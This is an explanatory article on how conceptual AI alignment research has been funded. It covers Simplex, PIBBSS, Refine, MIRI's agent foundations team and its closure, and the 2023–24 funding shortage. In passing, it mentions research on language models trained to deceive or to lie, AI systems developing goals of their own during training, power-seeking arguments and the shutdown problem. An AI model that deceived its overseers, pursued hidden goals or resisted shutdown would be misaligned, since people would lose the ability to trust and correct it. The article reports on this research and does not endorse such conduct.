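A funding proposal by Simplex, the organization that Shai and Riechers founded, describes a simple example. A source prints A, then B, then either letter depending on a coin toss, and starts again. An observer who begins reading at a random point gives each of the three steps a probability of 1/3. The probability that the first letter is A is therefore:

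⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × ½ = ½

If the observer sees an A, it came from the first step with probability ⅓ ÷ ½ = ⅔ and from the coin toss with probability ⅓. The next letter must be B after the first step and A after the coin toss, so if it is A, the observer knows exactly where the source is in its cycle.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point inside a triangle. With more complicated sources, the observer may never become certain, and the points can form a fractal. Shai, Riechers and their colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next symbol from such a source. They found the predicted fractal in the networks' internal activity, although training had rewarded only correct predictions. The networks also distinguished between situations that called for the same next prediction but would lead to different predictions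 later.

This is the kind of progress Ammann wanted, because an abstract theory had predicted a shape that anyone with the network could look for. PIBBSS helped by pairing Shai with an experienced research engineer, and said the pairing significantly improved the experiments. It is less clear how much the work depended on PIBBSS, since Ammann herself noted that the ideas were already relatively mature.

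Other funders then took over. In 2024 Simplex had a first donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 in speculation grants through SFF, and was looking for money to hire four more people. Riechers had turned down a tenure-track post in physics to do this work. *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) reports that Simplex had a grant from the Astera Institute by August 2025. Shai has also mentored at MATS. Like Timaeus, Simplex won continuing support for highly mathematical research that also included experiments.

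### Where the fellows went

PIBBSS had more than 73 alumni by mid-2026. In its call for a new cohort, it said past fellows had taken positions at Anthropic, Google, the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard, or started their own organizations. The list shows that fellows can find good jobs, but PIBBSS didn't say how many took each path, so it is unclear how many still do conceptual research.

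Yevgeny Liokumovich was already an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto when he joined the 2024 fellowship. He worked on singular learning theory, the mathematics behind Timaeus's research, and planned to guide his own students toward it. Weil also kept his university post and joined the PIBBSS board.

Guillaume Corlouer studied singular learning theory in very simple statistical models as a fellow in 2023. He and Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski were in the first group of affiliates the following year, when they studied lying in language models. Soto, who had worked on updateless decisions, later co-authored Jan Betley's 2025 experimental paper on models trained to write insecure code.

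Of these four, the two professors could stay close to their own disciplines, while the other two moved toward experiments on language models. PIBBSS mentions its most successful alumni most often, so the pattern may not hold for other alumni. But the pattern makes sense, because a professor's salary does not depend on convincing an AI safety funder every six months.

### Refine

Conjecture, the AI safety company, tried something more ambitious in 2022 with an incubator called Refine, which the LTFF funded. The LTFF had also paid for Refine's director, Adam Shimi, to move into alignment a year earlier. Shimi wanted to produce more people like John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, who had each created a distinctive agenda, rather than more researchers for existing agendas, so he looked for resourceful people who thought in ways unusual in the alignment community.

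Refine ended after one cohort of five. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) sets out the results:

- Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches.
- One was still developing an idea.
- One had found a neglected way to help build the field.
- One felt a need to learn more before working directly on alignment.

Shimi scored this as zero out of five. The program went well by a gentler standard. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and all said they would highly recommend the program. Several established researchers thought the participants had come to understand the alignment problem deeply. But Shimi had set a specific goal and did not replace it with an easier one afterward, which is rare in this field's program reports.

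He first blamed the recruiting. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups that alignment researchers and their friends already read, so it had little chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected harder for people who could cope with the insecurity of independent work, generate their own ideas and change their minds. He had spent much of the program commenting on participants' ideas before they understood the problem well enough, and would have preferred to start with a brief overview of existing research and exercises in finding its flaws.

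Shimi gave three reasons for not running a second cohort: doing it properly would take more effort, MATS was already doing a great job of training conceptual researchers, and he considered his own research at Conjecture more fundamental and more neglected. He had also come to doubt the goal of training people to invent new agendas, arguing that it leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. He thought that might be sensible if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own.

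MATS did not really fill the gap, though. Kidd explained when funding PIBBSS two years later that MATS chose participants to suit established mentors, not for their original ideas, and that its main program lasted only 10 weeks. Kidd thought that people who connect new theory with experiments, and sometimes start new lines of research, need 12 to 24 months of support. These people were also in little demand on the job market. By Kidd's standard, both Refine and the PIBBSS fellowship were far too short.

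Refine had no money of its own to support participants after the program. At least one of them, Leake, got funding from the LTFF. Teixeira, who had helped run Refine, later used that experience at PIBBSS.

### Philosophers and mathematicians

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, recruited academic philosophers for a fellowship in 2023. Their work was conceptual in the strictest sense, and much of it led to journal papers. One fellow, Elliott Thornley, won the top prize for work on the shutdown problem that year.

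J. Dmitri Gallow examined a common argument that almost any advanced AI system would seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Using decision theory, Gallow found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more options later. But Gallow found no tendency for it to acquire resources or improve itself, and concluded that the argument gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

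Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that building agents around language models could reduce the danger, because people can give such agents goals in ordinary language and read the plans they write. This argument is easier to test than Gallow's, since researchers can check whether a model's written plan matches what it does.

Several of these philosophers already had university posts, so universities could pay for their work after the fellowship. Philosophy departments have long employed people to make arguments that no experiment can settle, and journals have reviewers who can judge those arguments. Neither the departments nor the journals have to decide whether a paper will make AI safer. But a philosopher who wants a permanent job needs to write what other philosophers find interesting, and the fellowship could not create more permanent jobs.

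Iliad is aimed at mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. It first ran a research residency with PIBBSS, and in 2026 replaced it with two programs in London. The Iliad Intensive is a month-long course that covers topics from agent foundations to the theory of machine learning, with travel and housing paid. Participants who do very well have a better chance of joining the Iliad Fellowship, which supports three months of research with a mentor. After the fellowship, they have to find their own funding.

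The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which received money in SFF's 2025 round, held a seminar in 2026. It is too early to know how many attendees will stay in the field, or who will pay them if they do.

PIBBSS now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, though its fellowship has kept the old name. The organization raised the fellowship's stipend to $4,000 a month for the 2026 summer cohort in London and planned another cohort of about 20 fellows in Cape Town from November. Its longest positions are two-year postdoctoral posts studying the inner workings of neural networks, which it advertised with the Fields Institute, a mathematics center in Toronto, at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. The postdoctoral researchers will have far more time than fellows or affiliates to develop difficult mathematics.

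## MIRI's agent foundations team

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paid theorists salaries to work on agent foundations from 2013 to 2024, so they could spend years on a problem without applying for a new grant every few months. But MIRI still had to raise the money, and its donors found the work as hard to judge as funders of individual researchers did.

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mostly wrote about the dangers of AI and co-hosted a conference. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Jaan Tallinn, the Thiel Foundation and the cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb among its largest donors since 2000. In 2015 it raised $1.6 million and spent $1.65 million.

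### The 2016 reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Its staff found the research especially hard to assess, so they organized an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months for the review. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, split up four of the papers, with two advisers reading each. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

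The outside reviewers had to say who else worked on similar questions, whether the argument held up, and how hard it would be for others to get the same results. The advisers focused on whether the work could make AI safer. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how much the answers differed.

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had written software that can reason about programs that check proofs about other proof-checking programs, and so on to any chosen depth. An AI system might need this ability if it had to prove a new version of itself safe before installing it. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Both advisers doubted that the project mattered much for safety, because they expected real AI systems to rely on training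 and rules of thumb rather than proofs.

A second paper was about making predictions when the correct answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two." The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct argument, and listed errors in MIRI's proofs.

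Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive," with the proof-checking paper as the main exception. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They generally did not think solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for safety. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems all use deep learning.

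MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. That may have been true, but it also meant that Open Philanthropy could learn little from a bad review.

### Logical induction

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, conceded part of the criticism. He agreed that two of the papers were not especially compelling on their own, but argued that they were interesting for how they fitted together.

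Both papers concerned uncertainty about mathematics. For example, in ordinary probability theory, the claim that a certain very distant digit of π is 7 has a probability of either 0 or 1, because the definition of π already settles the answer. But a reasoner who cannot calculate the digit should assign the claim a probability of about 10 percent. One paper gave a method that respects logic, so that the probabilities of claims that exclude each other never add up to more than 100 percent. The other gave a method that learns from patterns, such as each digit appearing about a tenth of the time. The simple versions of the two methods turned out to be incompatible.

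Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016. It works like a betting market in which a computer program sets a price between $0 and $1 for a ticket on each mathematical statement. The ticket pays $1 if someone proves the statement, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The program has to set prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

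This one condition produces both kinds of good behavior. If tickets on "the digit is 7" kept selling for 30 cents, a trader could sell one for every distant digit and make about 20 cents on each, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. If the tickets for two claims that exclude each other cost $1.20 together, a trader could sell both and never pay out more than $1. The program that sets the prices is far too slow to use. Soares valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any good theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, even in principle.

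MIRI had not yet written up this result when Open Philanthropy arranged the reviews, and it asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential. Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation of it and wrote reviews. The outside experts did not review it, and they judged the two papers without seeing the idea that explained the papers' purpose.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy decided against the $1.5 million a year and gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which was MIRI's largest grant at the time. Open Philanthropy's staff did not trust their own negative assessment enough to give nothing. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and people qualified to judge its research were hard to find. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic about it. If the research was better than it looked, other funders were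 unlikely to support it.

Open Philanthropy's other reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. The advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having written in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001. MIRI might also draw more technical people into the field. Part of the money compensated its senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy could have defended any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that it felt would accurately signal its attitude. It warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing the grant after two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

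In October 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI, giving it $3.75 million over three years with the aim of covering about half of MIRI's budget. The increase followed a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's work. Its advisers still left it skeptical on balance, but this one review gave it a much more robust case that the research had at least some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement.

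### Would an open call have been less risky?

Some readers objected to the 2017 grant. In a forum discussion, one critic complained that Open Philanthropy had multiplied its funding for MIRI based on one person's opinion of a paper that had not been peer reviewed. The critic thought it looked like people giving money to their friends, and proposed that Open Philanthropy instead announce the exact questions it wanted answered, invite anyone to apply, and have a panel of experts judge the projects and the applicants. The critic also suggested giving a team of five about €1.5 million for five years, extending the grant only if the team met set milestones, and funding two groups instead of one.

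Another forum member liked the idea but doubted it would work. Researchers had not agreed on what good alignment research looked like or even stated the questions precisely, so Open Philanthropy could not write a specific call or give a panel settled standards. A large call might also encourage existing teams to relabel their current work as alignment research. The forum member thought long private conversations with promising groups would do more to build the right field.

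The critic answered that experts can judge whether an unproven idea is promising even when they disagree about whether it is true. The critic gave the example of Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1912. Many geologists rejected the theory, but the critic argued that they could have recognized it as worth pursuing despite its problems.

Open Philanthropy had in effect convened a panel the year before, and the result partly supports both sides. The outside experts caught mistakes that the authors had missed, which a funder should want to know. But the larger disagreement was about what future AI systems would be like, and a professor of computer science had no special authority on that in 2016. Open Philanthropy could have followed the critic's other suggestions without a panel, by making the second and third years of the grant conditional on agreed milestones or by dividing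 the money between two groups.

### What came of the later work

The team's best-known work is probably *Embedded Agency*, the series by Abram Demski and Garrabrant that won one of the AI Alignment Prizes. It mainly describes open problems rather than solving them. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) describes one of them, embedded world-models, as modeling a large physical environment that has no sharp boundary with the agent. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store a complete model of it. John Wentworth's first grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was for a theory of abstraction meant to help with this problem.

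Another of the problems, subsystem alignment, is how an agent can ensure that its parts do not work against it. Garrabrant co-authored Evan Hubinger's 2019 paper on one case of this problem, in which AI systems develop goals of their own during training. Hubinger later led experiments at Anthropic on language models deliberately trained to deceive. This is the clearest connection between the team's theory and work on real models.

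Garrabrant's last major result at MIRI was finite factored sets, which MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced. It is a way to work out which of two things comes first from statistics alone. Suppose someone records two lamps for 100 days:

| | Second lamp on | Second lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| First lamp on | 72 days | 8 days |
| First lamp off | 2 days | 18 days |

The lamps disagree on 10 percent of days whether the first lamp is on (8 of 80) or off (2 of 20). But they disagree on 3 percent of the days when the second lamp is on (2 of 74) and 31 percent of the days when it is off (8 of 26). Unless this pattern is a coincidence, it suggests that the first lamp is set first, and something unrelated then determines whether the second lamp copies it.

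The standard approach to inferring causes from data, developed largely by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, begins with a fixed list of variables. If the list contains only the two lamps, the approach shows that they are correlated but not which comes first. Garrabrant's method also considers variables built from the original ones, such as "the lamps disagree." In 2024 Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Magdalena Wache and others extended the idea to systems that can be described at several levels of detail, the subject Wache worked on as a PIBBSS fellow.

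Most people who have used the team's results are other theorists. Soares wrote in 2018 that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to, since its purpose was to make people less confused. Martín Soto's PIBBSS project on decisions under mathematical uncertainty, which Demski mentored, continued this line of research. The Alignment Research Center's search for rules for estimating what it cannot calculate is closely related.

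### The decision to stop publishing

In November 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares explained the policy in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018). One worry was that a better theory of how minds work could speed up dangerous AI. Researchers relied on probability theory, for example, to develop systems that recognize cats in photographs, even though the theory can't do this by itself. Soares thought it would be very hard to tell in advance which insights would help people build more capable AI.

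The other reasons were more practical. Researchers said they thought more freely in meetings that everyone had agreed to keep private. They also did not have to spend time explaining half-finished ideas. Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems.

It also made MIRI harder to evaluate. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had wanted to see an easier-to-evaluate case for agent foundations, good results from MIRI's newer research, or some other new benefit before it kept renewing its support. Open Philanthropy increased its funding even though MIRI then published less, granting it $2,652,500 over two years in 2019, on top of the 2017 money. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) gives almost no new assessment of the research, but explains that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments.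 Open Philanthropy used the same method for the $7,703,750 it gave in 2020. That grant and the money still due from 2019 gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, almost nine times as much as it received from Open Philanthropy in 2016.

Much of this money was not for agent foundations. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI concentrated on a new research program that involved far more engineering. In December 2020, Soares reported that this effort had "largely failed," meaning the leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Because most of the work was private, outsiders could not check whether it had been a reasonable bet, and other researchers could learn little from its failure. The agent foundations team continued to publish major results, but it worked in the same secretive organization. Demski later said that secret research had left him feeling somewhat burned out. He thought the lack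 of outside feedback had slowed MIRI down significantly, though some of his colleagues believed the opposite.

### Money from cryptocurrency

In May 2021 two cryptocurrency investors gave MIRI almost $20 million, more than Open Philanthropy had given in five years. An anonymous donor gave $15.6 million, of which MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million a year until 2025, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave the other $4.4 million.

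| Year | Source | Amount | Period or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | One year |
| 2016 | Blake Borgeson | $300,000 | |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| 2018 | 345 donors to a year-end fundraiser | $946,981 | |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 | Two years |
| 2020 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $300,000 | |
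| 2020 | LTFF | $100,000 | |
| 2021 | Anonymous Ethereum investor | $15,592,829 | At most $2.5 million a year through 2024 |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4,378,159 | |

The table leaves out many smaller gifts. By July 2022 MIRI had also received nearly $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

After 2021 MIRI relied heavily on money it had already raised. It held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2024, and said it hadn't needed one because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its alignment research. It spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year between 2019 and 2023. In 2024 it had revenue of $1.53 million and expenses of $6.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

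### The closure

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. Its leaders had come to believe that alignment research would not succeed in time, and that only an international agreement to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI was likely to prevent disaster. But their colleague Lisa Thiergart thought research was still MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theory for safety standards.

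The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's charity status with its own restricted funding, but decided to part ways. They did not explain in detail why they rejected the second option, which would have let donors who still believed in the work pay for it.

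MIRI could have afforded to keep the team for a while. At the end of 2024 MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated that $1.5 million a year would pay for four to six new researchers, or $250,000 to $375,000 each. At that rate, four theorists would have cost $1 million to $1.5 million a year, or 6 to 9 percent of the reserves, although costs have risen since 2016. MIRI aims to keep at least two years of reserves and had expected earlier in 2024 to fall below that, and it was also hiring for its new teams. But the reason it gave for not keeping the team was that its leaders had stopped believing in the research.

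Long-term support had spared the researchers frequent renewals, but it left them dependent on the opinion of two people. When a fellowship or an LTFF grant ended, a researcher could look for another funder who judged the work differently. The members of the MIRI team all had to look at the same time, after years when outsiders had seen only part of MIRI's work. The closure may also have made other funders more skeptical. One commenter argued that MIRI's admission of defeat had convinced many people that any similar approach was doomed.

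### Who pays for agent foundations now

Demski lost much of his research time in the first half of 2024 to discussions about the closure, and later to grant and job applications. About a month after leaving, he had no funding and asked readers to support him through monthly donations on Patreon. He hoped to get money directly from people who valued his work instead of regularly justifying it to grantmakers, though he didn't expect this to become his main income. Someone soon signed up for the highest tier, $500, and commenters told him to add bigger ones. One suggested a tier of $10,000 a month, roughly a researcher's salary.

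He planned to continue with agent foundations, mainly the question of when an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. He also intended to work more openly and began holding some of his research calls in public. He later took on participants in AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, to work on the same question.

Garrabrant and Eisenstat also continued as independent researchers. In 2025, SFF funded five recipients in or near agent foundations, including the Eisenstat Research Program. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen left the field and helped found the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes technology that would let parents choose genes for their children. The move fits the view of Soares and Yudkowsky, who believe that people are not currently intelligent enough to solve alignment and should first find ways to make humans smarter.

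Vanessa Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which also received SFF money in 2025. One of the five results MIRI submitted in 2016 was a draft by Kosoy, which received very mixed reviews. Kosoy regards the learning-theoretic agenda as the last best chance of solving the technical problem, and sees government action as a way to gain time for that work. In 2023 the LTFF and MIRI each paid half of Kosoy's stipend. The LTFF has since closed, and MIRI no longer has an agent foundations team.

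CORAL now finds new people partly through the PIBBSS fellowship, where Kosoy was a mentor in 2026. Applicants needed experience proving original theorems. Each fellow chose a project from Kosoy's list, usually to explain an existing idea from the agenda more rigorously than before. This requires less of newcomers than the $50,000 prize that attracted one entry, and the fellowship pays them while they learn the mathematics. Kosoy said exceptional fellows might receive a paid position at CORAL afterward, if CORAL had the money.

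## Why conceptual programs shrank in 2023 and 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford, closed two months before MIRI's agent foundations team did, and other conceptual programs had also ended or were getting by on less money. Funders were short of money at the time. The shortage is a good explanation for the stipends that researchers did not get, but a poor one for the program closures.

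### What shrank

The best public counts of researchers come from a yearly survey of research agendas in AI safety. The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, and the next, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, both estimate how many full-time researchers work on each agenda.

| Research | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 |
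| Natural abstractions (John Wentworth and others) | About 2 | 1 to 10 |
| Causal models of agents | 4 to 8 | 1 to 10 |
| Boundaries between agents and their surroundings | 1 | 0.5 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (conflict and cooperation between AI systems) | 15 | 10 to 50 |
| Tests of what existing models can do | About 63 | More than 100 |

In 2023, the thirteen theory agendas with a usable figure had 50 to 54 researchers in total. The 2024 edition mostly gives wide ranges, and a slightly different list of thirteen adds up to between 25 and 145. These counts therefore can't show whether the number of theorists rose or fell.

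The number of programs fell. The 2024 edition lists FHI and MIRI's agent foundations team in a "graveyard" of inactive groups, though it notes that some of MIRI's researchers continued elsewhere. Three small theory projects from 2023, with about five researchers in total, are also missing from the 2024 theory section. One new group, now called Dovetail, had two researchers and $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

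Conceptual research probably also shrank as a share of the field. Arb Research, which produced the 2025 edition, estimated that the field was growing by around 20 percent a year. At that rate, a group that stays the same size loses about a sixth of its share each year.

The surveys can miss early-stage conceptual research, which is a serious weakness for this question. The 2024 team spent only about an hour on each entry, used public information, and left out exploratory research and anything without a manifesto. A theorist still looking for the right question would not appear. Arb Research admitted that its own edition mostly captured "legible work on legible problems."

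The survey's funding figures are even less reliable. The 2023 edition lists at least $438,000 for Tamsin Leake's agenda, which attempts to give an AI system a goal written entirely in mathematics. The 2024 edition lists only $55,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024 combined.

### A steady total with a large shift inside it

Better totals come from Stephen McAleese, who added up grants from the main funders' databases in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

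| Funder | AI safety grants, 2023 | AI safety grants, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $30 million | $13.2 million |
| LTFF | $4.3 million | $4 million |
| Total | $80.3 million | $80.8 million |

By McAleese's count, the three funders together gave about as much in 2024 as in 2023. He counts more narrowly than Open Philanthropy, whose figure of $168 million for 2024 includes security and fieldbuilding, and he does not separate conceptual from empirical work.

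Most theorists depended more on SFF and the LTFF than on Open Philanthropy. In the 2024 survey, SFF or EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organization, had supported ten of the thirteen theory agendas. Open Philanthropy was listed as a funder of only one, and only through the MATS training program. Together, SFF and the LTFF gave $34.3 million to AI safety in 2023 and $17.2 million in 2024, about half as much. Theorists could therefore face a severe shortage even in a year when total funding did not fall.

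Newer funders did not fill this gap, because they wanted other kinds of research. Three of them supplied about $23 million in 2024:

- The National Science Foundation, an American government agency, gave $10 million. It asked for ways to monitor AI systems, inspect their inner workings and make them reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Open Philanthropy had contributed $5 million to the program.
- OpenAI gave $9.9 million, for subjects such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.
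- A fund set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $3 million, mainly for new ways to test models.

A theorist could perhaps have fitted a proposal to one of these calls, but only by moving toward experiments, or at least toward theory about current models.

### The FTX collapse

The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022. McAleese estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety by August, more than two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2023. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, and recipients had to return many of the grants they had received in the previous three months.

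Conceptual research was a small part of the Future Fund's giving, but its grants could be very large for theory. It awarded Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, $1.5 million for alignment theory. That is about 5 percent of the $32 million, but as much money as 36 average LTFF grants. McAleese warns that the fund may not have paid out everything it announced.

The collapse also came as more people were seeking funding. According to Bergal and colleagues, the LTFF received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Even with a constant budget, it would have had about 60 percent less money per application in early 2023 than in late 2021.

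### The shortage at the LTFF and Lightspeed

On July 3, 2023, the LTFF had $992,870 left and had been spending about $1 million a month. Its managers had already raised their threshold for funding, and they put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that still met it.

EA Funds expected donors to give the LTFF about $120,000 a month. Open Philanthropy had agreed to add two dollars for each dollar donated, up to $3.5 million over six months. The expected shortfall each month was therefore:

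$1,000,000 − 3 × $120,000 = $640,000

This came to $3.84 million over six months. EA Funds partly blamed the fall in donations on cryptocurrency and technology stocks, which had made many of its donors rich.

By December 21, donors had given at least $1.75 million, enough to use up the whole match and more than twice what EA Funds had forecast for the full six months. But the LTFF's grants still fell, from about $10 million in 2022 to $6.67 million in 2023 and $5.4 million in 2024, when it had planned to spend $8.4 million. Only part of the grant money went to AI safety.

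Lightspeed Grants, another funder backed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, aimed to give away $5 million in its first round in 2023. Grantmakers said that summer that it had received far more promising applications than it could fund. It still funded theory, including part of Kosoy's work and a $269,200 grant to Vivek Hebbar, which was more than 5 percent of the planned round. Hebbar belonged to a small group that had set out to study the "sharp left turn," a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow its alignment. The group had since moved on to the general theory of how goal-directed systems think. Its project is one of the three that disappeared from the survey's theory section the following year.

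### Open Philanthropy steps back from the LTFF

Open Philanthropy's decisions made the LTFF's shortage harder to manage. In 2022 it supplied about 45 percent of the LTFF's money, and Asya Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the fund. After FTX collapsed, both organizations wanted the LTFF to be more independent. In 2023 Bergal prepared to step down, and Open Philanthropy replaced its usual fixed grant with the temporary match. It did not commit to continue matching after six months.

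There were good reasons for this. Small projects would depend less on a single funder, and grantees would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Some LTFF managers had thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than the head of EA Funds considered necessary. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that the organization wanted to protect against its own blind spots while saving money for the projects it thought best.

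The LTFF had to find new donors when they were hardest to find. It was also one of the few funders that a theorist outside any organization could ask for a year's salary. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy's typical AI safety grant was about ten times as large as the LTFF's.

Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants grew by 38 percent in 2024, but this apparently did little for conceptual research, since that year's survey names Open Philanthropy as a funder of theory only once. It may not have turned down many theorists, though, because few of them ran organizations large enough to receive its usual grants.

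### Less time for theory

Some people stopped supporting theory because they expected advanced AI to arrive sooner. Suppose a theory needs ten years of work and is useful only if researchers finish it before dangerous systems exist. If a funder first thinks there is a 70 percent chance of having ten years and later lowers this to 30 percent, they should value the project less than half as much, even if their opinion of the mathematics stays the same.

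MIRI's leaders cited concerns about time as a reason for closing their team, and Adam Shimi had made a similar argument when Refine ended. Other programs rarely gave this reason, so it is hard to tell how much it influenced them.

Language models also changed the kind of system researchers thought they needed a theory of. Much of the older work was about hypothetical agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward), whereas a language model first learns to predict text. As *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* puts it, language models "ate the field," and people began to say the older theory was less relevant.

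The survey's team was not convinced, because OpenAI had trained its newest models, o1 and o3, with much more reinforcement learning, which made the old worries relevant again. Kosoy commented that a model trained only to predict text would not transform the world unless it was implicitly doing reinforcement learning. Researchers who left theory because of the first chatbots may have left too early.

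Others moved away from technical research altogether. In 2024, the career adviser 80,000 Hours made AI governance researcher its top recommended career, after four years of ranking technical safety first.

### Experiments became easier and better paid

In 2023, newcomers could start experimental work much more easily than theoretical work. The 2023 survey called research on models' internal mechanisms an excellent "on-ramp" with plenty of ready-made projects, though its author suspected that the subject already had enough people. Agent foundations had no comparable set of projects for newcomers.

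Companies also paid far more. McAleese estimated median salaries in 2023 at $200,000 at DeepMind, $290,000 at OpenAI and $360,000 at Anthropic. Kosoy's stipend, generous for a theorist, was $100,000 a year. McAleese put the four main companies' total spending on safety teams at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

Oliver Habryka's rule was to pay researchers 30 percent less than they could earn in industry. A researcher who could earn OpenAI's median pay would therefore receive $203,000, nearly five times the average LTFF grant. Habryka thought self-employed people should get another 20 to 40 percent to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. After FTX collapsed, he considered lowering stipends substantially, even if this meant losing a lot of talented people. High industry pay made the shortage worse, because the LTFF could either support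 fewer researchers or pay them less.

This pull changed what some groups studied without closing them, so a count of closures would leave out these changes. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory treats an agent's values as a collection of separate influences that compete to control its behavior. By 2024 the survey described it as "more of an empirical ML agenda," with at least $581,458 in announced funding for 2023 and 2024. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to prevent conflicts involving AI systems. In 2023 its listed work included a theory of how agents should stick to earlier commitments, and it later added a research agenda on measuring the traits that could lead to such conflicts. Both groups may simply have found better ways to answer their questions.

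### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005. It covered far more than alignment, including moral uncertainty, the risk of human extinction, and when sharing information is dangerous. Its funders included Elon Musk, the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* (2024).

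The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed its closure on the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring, so a new donation could not have saved it. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

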